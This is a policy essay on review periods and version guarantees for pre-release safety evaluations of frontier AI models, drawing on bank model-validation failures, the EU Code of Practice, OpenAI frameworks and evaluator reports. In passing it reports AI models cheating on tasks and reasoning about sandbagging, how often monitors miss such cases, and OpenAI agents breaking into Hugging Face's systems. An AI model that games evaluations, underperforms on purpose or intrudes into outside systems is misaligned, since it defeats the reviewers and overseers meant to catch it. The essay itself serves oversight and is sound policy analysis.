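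The inspector general also found that managers often couldn't tell from a validation report that the reviewers had run into difficulties. Of ten reviewers interviewed, nine described some limitation on their work, but only three had recorded any in their reports. The problems they mentioned included lack of time and missing or confusing documentation. Ten people is a small sample, and the inspector general chose which models to examine, so the proportions may not hold more widely. The remedy was a small change to the report template, which by August 2015 had a section for limitations that gave time constraints as an example. AI developers could also ask their internal reviewers to report such limitations.

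### Two models validated out of eleven

Seven years later, in December 2022, the Federal Reserve OIG reported a different failure, this time involving two families of models that help the Federal Reserve supervise small and medium-sized banks. SR/HC-SABR gives early warning of banks in financial trouble and helps decide which go on a watch list. BETR estimates how risky each part of a bank's business is, so that examiners know where to look.

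The Federal Reserve had created an oversight committee for such models in December 2019. The committee was to review each model and then pass it to a separate group for independent validation. By July 2022, 11 models from the two families were in use:

| Status in July 2022 | Models |
|---|---|
| Reviewed by the committee and independently validated | 2 |
| Reviewed but not validated | 2 |
| Neither reviewed nor validated | 7 |

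After more than two and a half years, nine of the 11 models had no independent validation. One of the other two had passed validation in December 2020 and had not been validated again. Staff compared the models' predictions with actual outcomes every quarter, which could reveal a model that was performing badly but was a weaker safeguard than an independent review of the model's design.

The seven unreviewed models had all gone into use before the committee existed, so it started with a backlog. Its members were volunteers with other main jobs, and in 2020 they spent much of their time working out how the pandemic might affect the models. An official also said the committee was waiting for developers to update the seven models before reviewing them. This left old models in use unchecked for as long as the updates took, though it could be sensible to hold off validating a model that was about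 to change.

The independent validators couldn't start until the committee had finished. Committee members said the validators gave priority to stress-test models and didn't always have time for the others. The validators agreed that stress-test models came first but said they had staff available. The inspector general didn't settle which side was right and recommended that the two groups share information about their resources. Part of the delay may have come from each group thinking the other was busy.

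A minimum review period would not have helped with these seven models, because nobody had begun to review them. The reviews needed a deadline for starting and enough staff. The inspector general recommended a plan with expected completion times, an assessment of whether both groups had enough staff, and a formal procedure for telling users when a model hadn't been validated. The Federal Reserve agreed and promised the plan for the first quarter of 2023 and the procedure for the second. It also said the committee would recommend extra controls for models still awaiting review.

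Record-keeping was also a problem. The committee kept two lists of models, neither of which gave the dates of planned validations. One list omitted the BETR models and hadn't been updated since October 2020. The committee tracked its reviewers' findings through meeting minutes and an internal website, so the inspector general had to search several documents to learn whether anyone had acted on them. The Federal Reserve agreed to merge the lists and to track findings formally.

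Commercial banks are short of validators too. RMA found that banks with more than $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 internal validation staff and wanted 18 more. Respondents named cost (69%) and talent (56%) as the main obstacles to expanding. AI developers would draw on an even more specialised pool. A company that guarantees its reviewers more time per model without hiring more of them could develop a backlog too.

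### JPMorgan's new risk model

JPMorgan's loss in 2012 is the best-documented case of a bank hurrying a model through validation. It involved value at risk, or VaR, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in one day of ordinary trading. If $L$ is the day's loss, the 95% VaR is the amount $v$ for which

$$P(L > v) = 0.05,$$

so losses should exceed it on about one trading day in 20. The bank set limits on VaR. Slides in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) show that a business unit over its limit had to start reducing its exposure immediately, unless senior staff granted an exception.

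JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's surplus deposits. Its London traders also ran the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, a collection of bets on whether companies would pay their debts. According to Levin's letter, in the early summer of 2011 the office's head of credit trading, Javier Martin-Artajo, asked its senior analyst, Patrick Hagan, to design new VaR models that would produce lower figures. In October he asked for a related model to replace the one the bank used for daily risk measurement and public filings. Hagan told Senate investigators that he was pressured to work quickly and finished the model in two months.

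The people who wanted a new model did have an argument. Hagan said that losses should have exceeded the bank's regulatory VaR on at least five days in 100, yet in the previous year they had never done so. If each day were independent, the chance of that happening over 250 trading days would be

$$0.95^{250} \approx 0.000003,$$

or about three in a million. Trading days aren't independent, and a calm year could produce the same result, so this doesn't prove that the old model overstated the risk. It was a reasonable question for a validator to investigate.

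In January 2012 the portfolio put both the office and the whole bank over their VaR limits for four days in a row. The office's staff pressed for approval of Hagan's model, which they expected to cut the measured risk by 44%, when they could have sold some positions instead. An internal email that month urged colleagues to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". Another predicted that the limit problems would end as soon as the new method took effect, which the sender expected within days. According to JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update*, senior management temporarily raised the bank-wide limit because it expected the new model to give a lower figure.

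The bank's Model Review Group approved the model in late January, although it still had questions about how the model worked and how staff would put it into operation. Neither the group nor the regulators had tested one component, a set of analytical tools called West End. On the day the model came into use, the portfolio's VaR fell by half, and both the office and the bank were well below their limits again.

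The traders then had room to buy more. Between January and March, the portfolio's notional size, the face value of its bets, grew from about $51 billion to $157 billion. The old model would have shown the larger portfolio breaking both limits, but the new one showed no further breach. On 23 March the head of the office, Ina Drew, ordered trading to stop, but the existing positions kept losing money.

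In May the bank found that the new model wasn't working properly. Staff had introduced errors by entering trading data into spreadsheets by hand, and repeated corrections to the formulas had caused further problems. JPMorgan went back to the old model, and the office's VaR nearly doubled. By December the portfolio's losses had passed $6.2 billion.

That September the bank had introduced another VaR model, which lowered the results by about 20%. Levin was suspicious of this change too. If the September model was sound, the old one had somewhat overstated the risk, but by much less than the January model had implied.

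### What haste did and did not cause

The bank put a faulty model into use partly because it rushed. The review group approved the model with questions still open, and the bank ran it on spreadsheets because it hadn't built an automated system. With more time, the group might have tested West End and the bank might have automated the data entry. The faulty value-at-risk (VaR) figures then removed a constraint on the traders, who were tripling the portfolio at the time.

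Even so, a guaranteed number of days might not have stopped the approval. Hagan said he needed two months from October to finish the model, so the reviewers could have had it for up to two months before they approved it. The public record does not show how much of that time they spent on it. A guaranteed 30 days might already have run out by the time the limits were broken and the pressure rose. A rule against approving a model while important questions remained unanswered would have suited this case better.

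A longer review might also have left the trading much as it was, because management might have waived the limits while the review continued. Under the old model, the office would have remained over its limits, and management would have had to cut the positions or make an exception. It had already made one exception by raising the limit for the whole bank.

Much of the damage had other causes. The traders were following a plan to reduce the portfolio's capital requirement by buying positions meant to offset existing ones, but the purchases made the portfolio larger and riskier. From January to April, the portfolio breached its five types of risk limit and advisory more than 330 times, and managers ignored the breaches, raised the limits or disputed the results. At the end of February, a separate model estimated that the office could lose $6.3 billion over a year in a worst case. A senior risk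 manager dismissed the figure as "garbage", but it was close to the actual loss and was available before the traders made their largest purchases in the second half of March.

The losses also took longer to discover because traders valued their positions favourably. JPMorgan later added $660 million to the portfolio's reported first-quarter losses. The US Securities and Exchange Commission attributed the delay partly to an ineffective control group that was supposed to check those valuations. The VaR model's validators were not involved in that failure.

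The deepest problem may have been the Model Review Group's limited authority, which extra weeks for review would have done little to fix. When the OCC examined the bank afterwards, it found 40 VaR models in use that the group had rejected. In other cases the group had found significant deficiencies and approved the model anyway, which the examiners took as a sign of its low standing. They concluded that the group couldn't provide the effective challenge that regulators expect of validators.

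The OCC also found that the bank had used a VaR model at its Chief Investment Office for several years without the required internal approval. The Model Review Group never completed its review because the developers hadn't supplied the documents it had asked for, and it didn't raise the matter with senior management. Since this review stalled without any time pressure, a guarantee for frontier models would need to cover stalled reviews too, for instance by holding back release until reviewers have received the material they need and finished their work.

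## What current rules and company policies promise

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, released in July 2025, states in an appendix that model evaluators should have at least 20 business days. The American laws and OpenAI policies discussed below give no such figure. None of these texts, including the Code, guarantees that the model reviewers test is the one the public will get.

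### The EU's 20 business days

The Code is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act gives extra duties to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Signing the Code is voluntary, according to an account of its safety and security chapter by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on evaluation, and Meta had refused to sign. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the Act but must show in another way that they meet them.

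Appendix 3.4 of the chapter lists what signatories must provide to the teams that evaluate their models. This includes access, information, computing power, staff, and enough time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk, the test method and how new that method is. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods. A signatory could therefore allow less time and argue that its case was unusual, though 15 days would be easier to defend than three.

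Appendix 3.5 also requires signatories to give independent outside evaluators adequate time, and it refers back to Appendix 3.4, so the example applies to contracted reviewers as well as employees. The reference to new methods could also help a reviewer in Apollo's position with Claude Opus 4.6, since the time needed to develop new experiments would be a reason for a longer review.

The Code doesn't specify what starts the evaluators' review period. The period should fall before release, because the Code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. METR's work on GPT‑5 shows why the starting point matters. METR had exactly 20 business days, counting the day it received its first checkpoint but not the day of release. But it shared its preliminary results on the 17th business day, and the first checkpoint wasn't necessarily the model that shipped. Designing and debugging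 tests also count towards the Code's 20 days, so some of that time could pass before a release candidate exists.

Among the review periods published since the start of 2025, only METR's time with GPT‑5 reaches 20 business days by any count. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. These periods suggest that the Code hasn't made 20 business days the normal length of an outside review. They don't prove that Anthropic broke the Code, because the Code gives that figure only as an example and other evaluators may have had longer.

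### When a signatory can do without outside evaluators

A signatory to the Code doesn't need an outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published, or have completed the full risk assessment and had its report submitted to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The signatory must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

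The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The signatory doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- The signatory knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

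The exemption makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of a model that evaluators have already examined. A new flagship would usually fail the benchmark condition. However, the signatory makes the comparison itself, and lightweight benchmarks may miss problems that take an outside evaluator weeks to find. To limit this risk, the Code requires a wide safety margin for uncertainty and a written justification in the report to the AI Office.

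The exemption would be hard to use for a change made during a model's first review. A checkpoint still under review hasn't completed its risk assessment, so the developer can't yet use it as the reference for its replacement. The developer could try comparing the replacement with an older model, but would still have to meet all three conditions.

Signatories may also go ahead without outside evaluators if they searched early and failed to find qualified ones. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. This is separate from the 20 days for testing, so a developer that ran one after the other would need 40 business days (eight weeks), plus any time for contracts. If the search fails, the signatory must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

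### Which version the Code covers

In the Code, "model" refers to a family of versions. When signatories assess risk, the word generally covers the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. Evaluators should have access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. They should also get information such as the system prompt.

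This definition suits capability tests. Signatories must separately test how well their safeguards work, including against deliberate attempts to defeat them, and match the tools and software they expect users to have. But the Code doesn't require developers to stop changing the release candidate once testing starts, or to give outside evaluators the final candidate before launch, so a developer could give them a closely related model instead.

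Before launch, a signatory to the Code doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that it judges "still appropriate". For example, if it retrains a model after the evaluators have finished and decides that the new training hardly affected the model's hacking ability, it can keep the old hacking results. That decision may be reasonable, but the Code gives outside evaluators no right to check it before release.

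The rule is stricter for a model that already has a report. Signatories must update the report if they have reason to believe their case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The Code's examples include a material change in capability through further post-training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use. A signatory that deliberately makes such a change must finish a full new assessment and update the report before the changed version reaches the market. This is close to a promise of re-review, although what counts as "material" is very open to dispute and the new assessment may reuse earlier results.

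Outside evaluators are most clearly promised access to the actual product after its release. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on the market, its available reasoning and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Models that qualify as similarly safe or safer are exempt from this too. The developer normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days after learning of them. This access can reveal differences between the reviewed and released models, but only once people are using the released one.

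### What the AI Office can see

A signatory must send the AI Office a report on the model by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes the versions being released, the test results, and the access and other resources that internal and outside evaluators received. A signatory can instead arrange for outside evaluators to tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they received. This would be the better choice for a developer that wants to show it kept a promise about review time, because the evaluators would confirm the dates themselves.

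The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith. In that case, the signatory must send an interim report without delay, explaining why it decided to release the model and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision. The interim report doesn't have to describe the evaluators' access and resources, so the AI Office might not learn until three weeks after launch that a reviewer had only three days to evaluate the model.

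The public may see much less than the full report. Under the European Commission's Code, signatories should publish a summary if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the Code does not specifically require it to include the dates of the review.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to breaches of the Act, so a signatory that gave its evaluators 19 days wouldn't owe a fine just for giving less time than the Code's example. But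 a very short review could count against it if the Commission questioned whether it had evaluated the model properly.

The Commission's new powers make it easier to investigate a developer's account of a review. They don't require a developer to get the Commission's approval before launching a model, so a poor review might still be discovered too late to affect the release.

### OpenAI's policies

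OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires automated tests of every covered model before deployment. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or evaluation by an outside organisation. OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee.

None of these steps has a minimum time. OpenAI says it needs automated tests that can keep up with more frequent releases, backed by periodic deeper checks. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for more evidence that safeguards work, but it is supposed to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A long review is still allowed, but this gives the group a reason to hesitate before asking for one.

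OpenAI's framework makes outside testing conditional. If OpenAI decides that a deployment needs deeper testing of dangerous capabilities, it will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". It will have outsiders stress test its safeguards if it thinks the deployment warrants this and high-quality testing is available. Reviewers therefore have no general right under the framework to see a model, and no grounds under it to complain that their time was too short.

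OpenAI's framework is more specific about which version is tested. The tests are meant to approximate what an attacker could get out of the "deployment candidate model" with the strongest settings and the best available tools. To learn about this model, OpenAI may test a separate variant that hardly ever refuses. The release candidate is the right target for a capability test, but OpenAI doesn't promise to leave it unchanged after testing.

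A model comes back under the framework if a later change makes the existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable", or if an update produces an unexpectedly large gain in capability. OpenAI says that fine-tuned or compressed versions of a model below its "High" danger threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless it has reason to believe capability has increased significantly. OpenAI therefore decides which changes are small enough to avoid another review.

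OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both its safety framework under Californian law and the public summary of the framework it uses under the EU Code. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and gives no review period. This is weaker than the Code, which requires signatories to ensure that outside evaluators test the model unless an exemption applies. The full framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office may contain more, and the commitments OpenAI made by signing the Code still apply despite the summary's looser wording.

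OpenAI has been changing its rules since July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after concluding that Astra might have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement-learning training aimed at deployment. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its outputs.) The pause shows the company can stop work for safety reasons, but it was a response to one episode and didn't entitle reviewers to two weeks with the next model.

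By November, OpenAI had described a more formal sequence in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model moves from research to use by employees and then to release outside the company, with a safety review before each move. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases and says it held back GPT‑6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards. A review that can stop a model may protect people better than a fixed number of days, provided the reviewers can resist pressure to approve. A minimum period would still help reviewers because they would not have to justify every extra day.

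OpenAI also wants some safety checks to happen earlier. Its September 2026 paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would become a safety case, an evidence-backed argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and describes the current text as early guidelines. Such documentation could give reviewers a head start, but it would describe a model that was still changing.

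### Other developers and evaluators

Anthropic says in its system card that it also based its judgments of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on the release candidate. But a system card reports what a developer did with one model, without obliging the developer to do the same with the next.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published guidance describing how its member firms use outside assessments "where appropriate". The Forum distinguishes between assessing what a model can do and assessing the measures meant to keep it safe, and says that outsiders can contribute to both. These tasks call for different versions of the model, so a guarantee of access to "the model" could leave a reviewer without one of the versions needed.

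Governments are also working on common methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers guidance for third-party evaluators. Shared methods could save evaluators some preparation time, but the guidance can't make developers hand over models sooner.

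### State laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators, give reviewers a minimum amount of time, or keep the reviewed version unchanged.

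California's law could still make a company's own guarantee enforceable. A large developer that breaks its published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI replaced "may solicit" with a promise of 20 business days on the release candidate, California's attorney general could sue it for releasing the model on day ten. This gives companies a reason to keep their wording vague. A developer may change its framework, but it must publish a material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Anyone drafting a guarantee could ask for longer notice, so that the developer can't drop the promise just before a launch.

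ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It would be easier to prove that a company missed a promised review date than that its whole culture was careless.

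New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it follows California's approach of published safety frameworks and, like California's law, has no minimum review period.

### Government testing and the White House accord

Published descriptions of the US institute's August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic don't specify how many days the institute gets for review. In practice, the US and British institutes have had about a week or less with recent Claude models. The British institute apparently didn't get early access to Mythos 5.1, whatever the private terms of its arrangement.

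The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro. Neither account mentions a minimum review period or a right to test the release version. OpenAI says its embedded assessors help it meet the accord. Mowshowitz reports that six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but they will assess training and internal use rather than a particular release.

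### The texts compared

| Text | Time promised | Version promised | Binding or not | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | "At least 20 business days", as an example | Relevant versions, including the least safeguarded; no freeze | Voluntary, though the AI Act's duties are binding | AI Office |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | None | Tests approximate the "deployment candidate model"; no freeze | Company policy | Safety Advisory Group and board committee |
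| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | None | Models tested before deployment; no freeze | Enforceable as a published framework under SB 53 | California's attorney general; AI Office for EU duties |
| California's SB 53 | None | None; developers report on new or substantially modified models | Law | California's attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | None | Law from January 2027 | New York's authorities |
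| US institute's 2024 agreements | None in published descriptions | New models, before and after release | Voluntary | The institute and the developer |
| White House accord | None reported | None reported | Voluntary | External auditor and board committee |

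## Setting the length of the review

The EU Code gives 20 business days as an example but no calculation behind it. A drafter can work out a figure by listing the reviewers' tasks, estimating how long each takes and checking which can overlap. The result also depends on which day counts as the first and whether the reviewers are free when the model arrives.

### An illustrative schedule

Suppose one team of contracted reviewers tests a new flagship model for dangerous capabilities. The durations in this schedule are illustrative assumptions.

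| Task | Business days | When |
|---|---|---|
| Access and set-up | 2 | Days 1–2 |
| Automated tests | 4 | Days 3–6 |
| Elicitation and repair of faulty tests | 8 | Days 7–14 |
| Expert red-teaming | 10 | Days 3–12, alongside the tests and elicitation |
| Analysis and report | 4 | Days 15–18 |
| Developer's response | 2 | Days 19–20 |

The durations add up to 30 days, but the review takes 20 because red-teaming happens alongside other work. A review takes as long as its longest chain of tasks that have to follow one another. Here that chain is set-up, automated tests, elicitation, report and response, which take 2 + 4 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 20 days. The chain through red-teaming takes only 18 days, so the red-teamers could overrun by two days without delaying anyone, and halving their time wouldn't bring the release forward.

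If the team discovers a faulty test on day 14, perhaps one that assumed a tool the model didn't have, and needs four days to rerun the automated tests, the review takes 24 days. A guarantee of exactly 20 days would leave the team four days short. METR found seven such faults in its own test suite while evaluating GPT‑5.1-Codex-Max.

There is limited evidence for these durations. With GPT‑5.1-Codex-Max, METR could query a checkpoint from the first day but waited three working days for OpenAI's most important answers to its questions, so two days for set-up is realistic only if the developer has prepared. After OpenAI warned of a bug, METR collected its results for the final model within a week, so four days for automated tests is plausible for a team with a working test suite.

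Ten days of red-teaming may be a little short. miclchen lists two weeks for a team that tested GPT‑5 against prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that the model reads). In the same list, miclchen quotes OpenAI's statement that Microsoft's red team spent several weeks on the model, with more than 70 experts.

The developer's two days are enough to correct errors in the report and decide whether to delay the launch, but probably not to build and test a fix. For comparison, METR published its report on GPT‑5.1-Codex-Max three working days after sending OpenAI a preliminary version.

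The schedule also assumes that the tests already exist, which was not true for Apollo with Claude Opus 4.6. New tests can be slow and expensive to develop. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a client who wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Evaluators have to do work like this before the model arrives, or the review has to be longer.

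With a five-day window, the team in the example would spend two days on set-up and three on testing. It would complete three of the four days of automated tests and three of the ten days of red-teaming, with no time for elicitation or a report. A team that had tested the developer's previous model might skip the set-up, but after four days of automated tests it would have one day left for everything else. Five days may be enough to notice that a model scores much higher than its predecessor on existing tests, but not to establish that it lacks a dangerous ability.

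### What more elicitation buys

Elicitation is the longest task on the longest path, so it is the obvious place to try to save time. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its study of time horizons. Two engineers working for eight days would supply just over three engineer-weeks, so the eight days in the schedule are reasonable if at least two people do the work.

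Starace's own experiment shows how much the scaffold can matter. It compared three scaffolds on five models, using GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, excluding runs affected by a software defect. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. GPT‑5.5's gap was only 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results didn't support this. The simplest scaffold also came with different tools, which could account for some of its lower scores.

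Starace also cites Pimpale and colleagues' finding that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. A reviewer who stopped after the first attempt would have reported about half the score the model could reach.

METR's results have been less dramatic. In an early experiment with 195 tasks, METR (2024) found that OpenAI's post-training raised GPT‑4's success rate from 5% to 30% with the same basic scaffold. Adding better prompts, more tools and a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step raised the rate to 38%, an improvement that could be due to chance. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding tools with METR's default scaffolds. Neither tool beat the default scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT‑5.

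These findings are compatible if most of the gain comes from replacing a poor setup with a competent one. A team that brings a well-tuned scaffold to a familiar kind of model may need fewer than eight days. An unfamiliar kind of model is harder to judge. METR tested o1-mini and o1-preview, early examples of models trained to reason at length before answering, and could not confidently put an upper limit on what they could do.

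Reviewers can also uncover more of a model's abilities by letting each attempt run longer. They usually limit an attempt by the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular tested the effect of raising this limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

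AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' time horizon on narrow cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. This horizon is the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. On one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a limit below 30 million tokens.

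Longer attempts mostly require more money and machine time. At 50 million tokens, AISI's average attempt cost about $10. But each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each gain of that size cost twice as much as the one before. The benefit of a higher limit also varies by subject. On a test of health questions, every model AISI tried levelled off within its usual limit, and GPT‑5.1-Codex-Max improved only modestly on METR's tasks beyond 5 million tokens.

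It is hard to say when elicitation is finished. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, and calls the right amount of effort an open question. It suggests matching what a motivated bad actor would do and considers going further probably too conservative. The EU Code similarly asks signatories to at least match the relevant attackers. This standard is hard to meet in a short review, because attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

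AISI's work offers a more practical stopping rule, at least for cyber tasks. If the score is still rising when an attempt reaches its limit, AISI treats the score as a lower bound. AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra tokens no longer help a model solve harder tasks. A contract could require reviewers to keep testing until that point or report that they ran out of time.

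### Machine time and human time

An attack that works once in 50 tries already takes many runs to detect, and rarer behaviour takes more. If a behaviour appears with probability $p$ in each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing it, a reviewer needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

If a behaviour appears on average once in 1,000 runs, reviewers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 1,000 runs, the chance is only 63%. These figures apply to one set of conditions, so repeating the same prompt 3,000 times would reveal little about how the model responds to other prompts.

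If each run takes an hour, 3,000 runs would take 125 days one after another but only 30 hours with 100 running at a time. At AISI's average of $10 per run, they would cost $30,000. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, published in the proceedings of a 2026 machine-learning conference, shows that such speed is achievable. Its system cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by spreading tests over hundreds of virtual machines. The project completed 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000.

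Outside reviewers often can't work this way, because the developer limits how fast they can query the model. Testers told Axios that they often share a single access point with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. If the limit allowed only ten runs at once, the 3,000 runs would take 12.5 days around the clock, nearly half of the illustrative review's four calendar weeks. A guaranteed number of days should therefore come with a guaranteed rate of use. The EU Code partly addresses this problem by requiring enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and reruns.

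Reading the results takes much more human time. At five minutes per transcript, 3,000 transcripts would keep one person busy for 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. AI screening can greatly reduce this. METR used GPT‑5 to screen 385 runs of GPT‑5.1-Codex-Max for cheating. GPT‑5 flagged 27, and METR's staff confirmed 14 after reading them. If AI flagged transcripts at the same rate, a person would need to read about 210 of the 3,000, which would take 17.5 hours.

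The human check still matters because a few runs can change the result. Scoring those 14 runs as failures lowered the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. In a separate check for sandbagging, the AI monitor flagged seven runs, all of them false alarms.

A monitor can also miss things. METR's monitor caught 95% of known examples of cheating by other models, but only 79% of artificial examples of reasoning about sandbagging. If a monitor misses 21% of cases at random, 3,000 runs give about a 91% chance of catching a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 runs, and the reviewer needs about 3,800 runs to get back to 95%. More runs won't help if the monitor always misses a particular kind of behaviour, so people should also read a random sample of the transcripts that the monitor didn't flag.

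AI can help with unexpected behaviour too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used language models to inspect its logs and found previously unreported behaviours. But someone still has to work out what a strange result means, design a follow-up test and run it, and each step depends on the one before. Adding machines therefore shortens the four days of automated tests more easily than the eight days of elicitation.

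Reviewers might also need fewer runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test question is to produce a harmful answer, even if the model hasn't yet given one. It then measures how quickly the highest of these probabilities grow as questions are added. From 1,000 questions, the method can forecast the worst cases among 100,000. The forecasts can depend heavily on which questions the tester chose, so it would be risky to replace a long test with them, though they are useful alongside one.

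### The review clock

METR's log for GPT‑5.1-Codex-Max is a useful test of any rule for starting the review clock. Depending on the rule, the same review lasted anywhere from 5 to 11 weekdays before METR published its report:

| Event that starts the clock | Date | Weekdays before 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| METR gets its first checkpoint | 4 November | 11 |
| METR gets the checkpoint that OpenAI later names as final | 7 November | 8 |
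| OpenAI tells METR that this checkpoint is final | 11 November | 6 |
| OpenAI warns of a bug and suggests new runs | 12 November | 5 |

A developer could honestly report any of these numbers. To prevent this, a guarantee should list what reviewers must have before the first day counts:

- the release candidate, with the safeguards and system prompt that will ship;
- a helpful-only version, if the review covers dangerous capabilities;
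- access to the model's reasoning;
- any tools or settings that the developer knows will improve performance;
- answers to the reviewers' most important questions about training;
- the promised rate of use;
- an agreement about whether the developer may keep the reviewers' prompts and the model's answers.

METR asked OpenAI for several of these. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any techniques known to improve performance drastically and hadn't directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR relied on these statements without verifying them independently. The last item on the list matters because a developer that keeps the prompts could end up training a later model on the tests. METR could see GPT‑5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning only through an access point without "zero data retention", a setting under which the developer keeps no copies. The EU Code says that signatories won't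 undermine outside evaluations by storing or analysing test data without the evaluators' express permission.

The review period should start when the reviewers confirm that everything on the list works, so that the developer can't start it by emailing a broken link. If the reviewers had one business day to confirm this or name the missing item, they couldn't delay the start indefinitely.

The clock should pause when the developer causes a delay, for example through an outage, a lower usage limit than it promised or a late answer to an agreed question, but not when the reviewers are short of staff. A pause wouldn't make up for a bug like the one of 12 November, because OpenAI's warning took only a moment to send but affected days of earlier work. In such cases, the guarantee should add the time needed to rerun the affected tests, which is four days in the illustrative schedule.

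These pauses and additions should be automatic, because reviewers may hesitate to ask for them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies because the companies give them access voluntarily. If an unexpected problem arises, such as an alarming result that nobody yet understands, the lead reviewer could have the right to extend the review once, by up to five days. A committee at the developer whose members aren't responsible for the launch date could decide on any longer extension. The launch team should not be able to shorten the review period.

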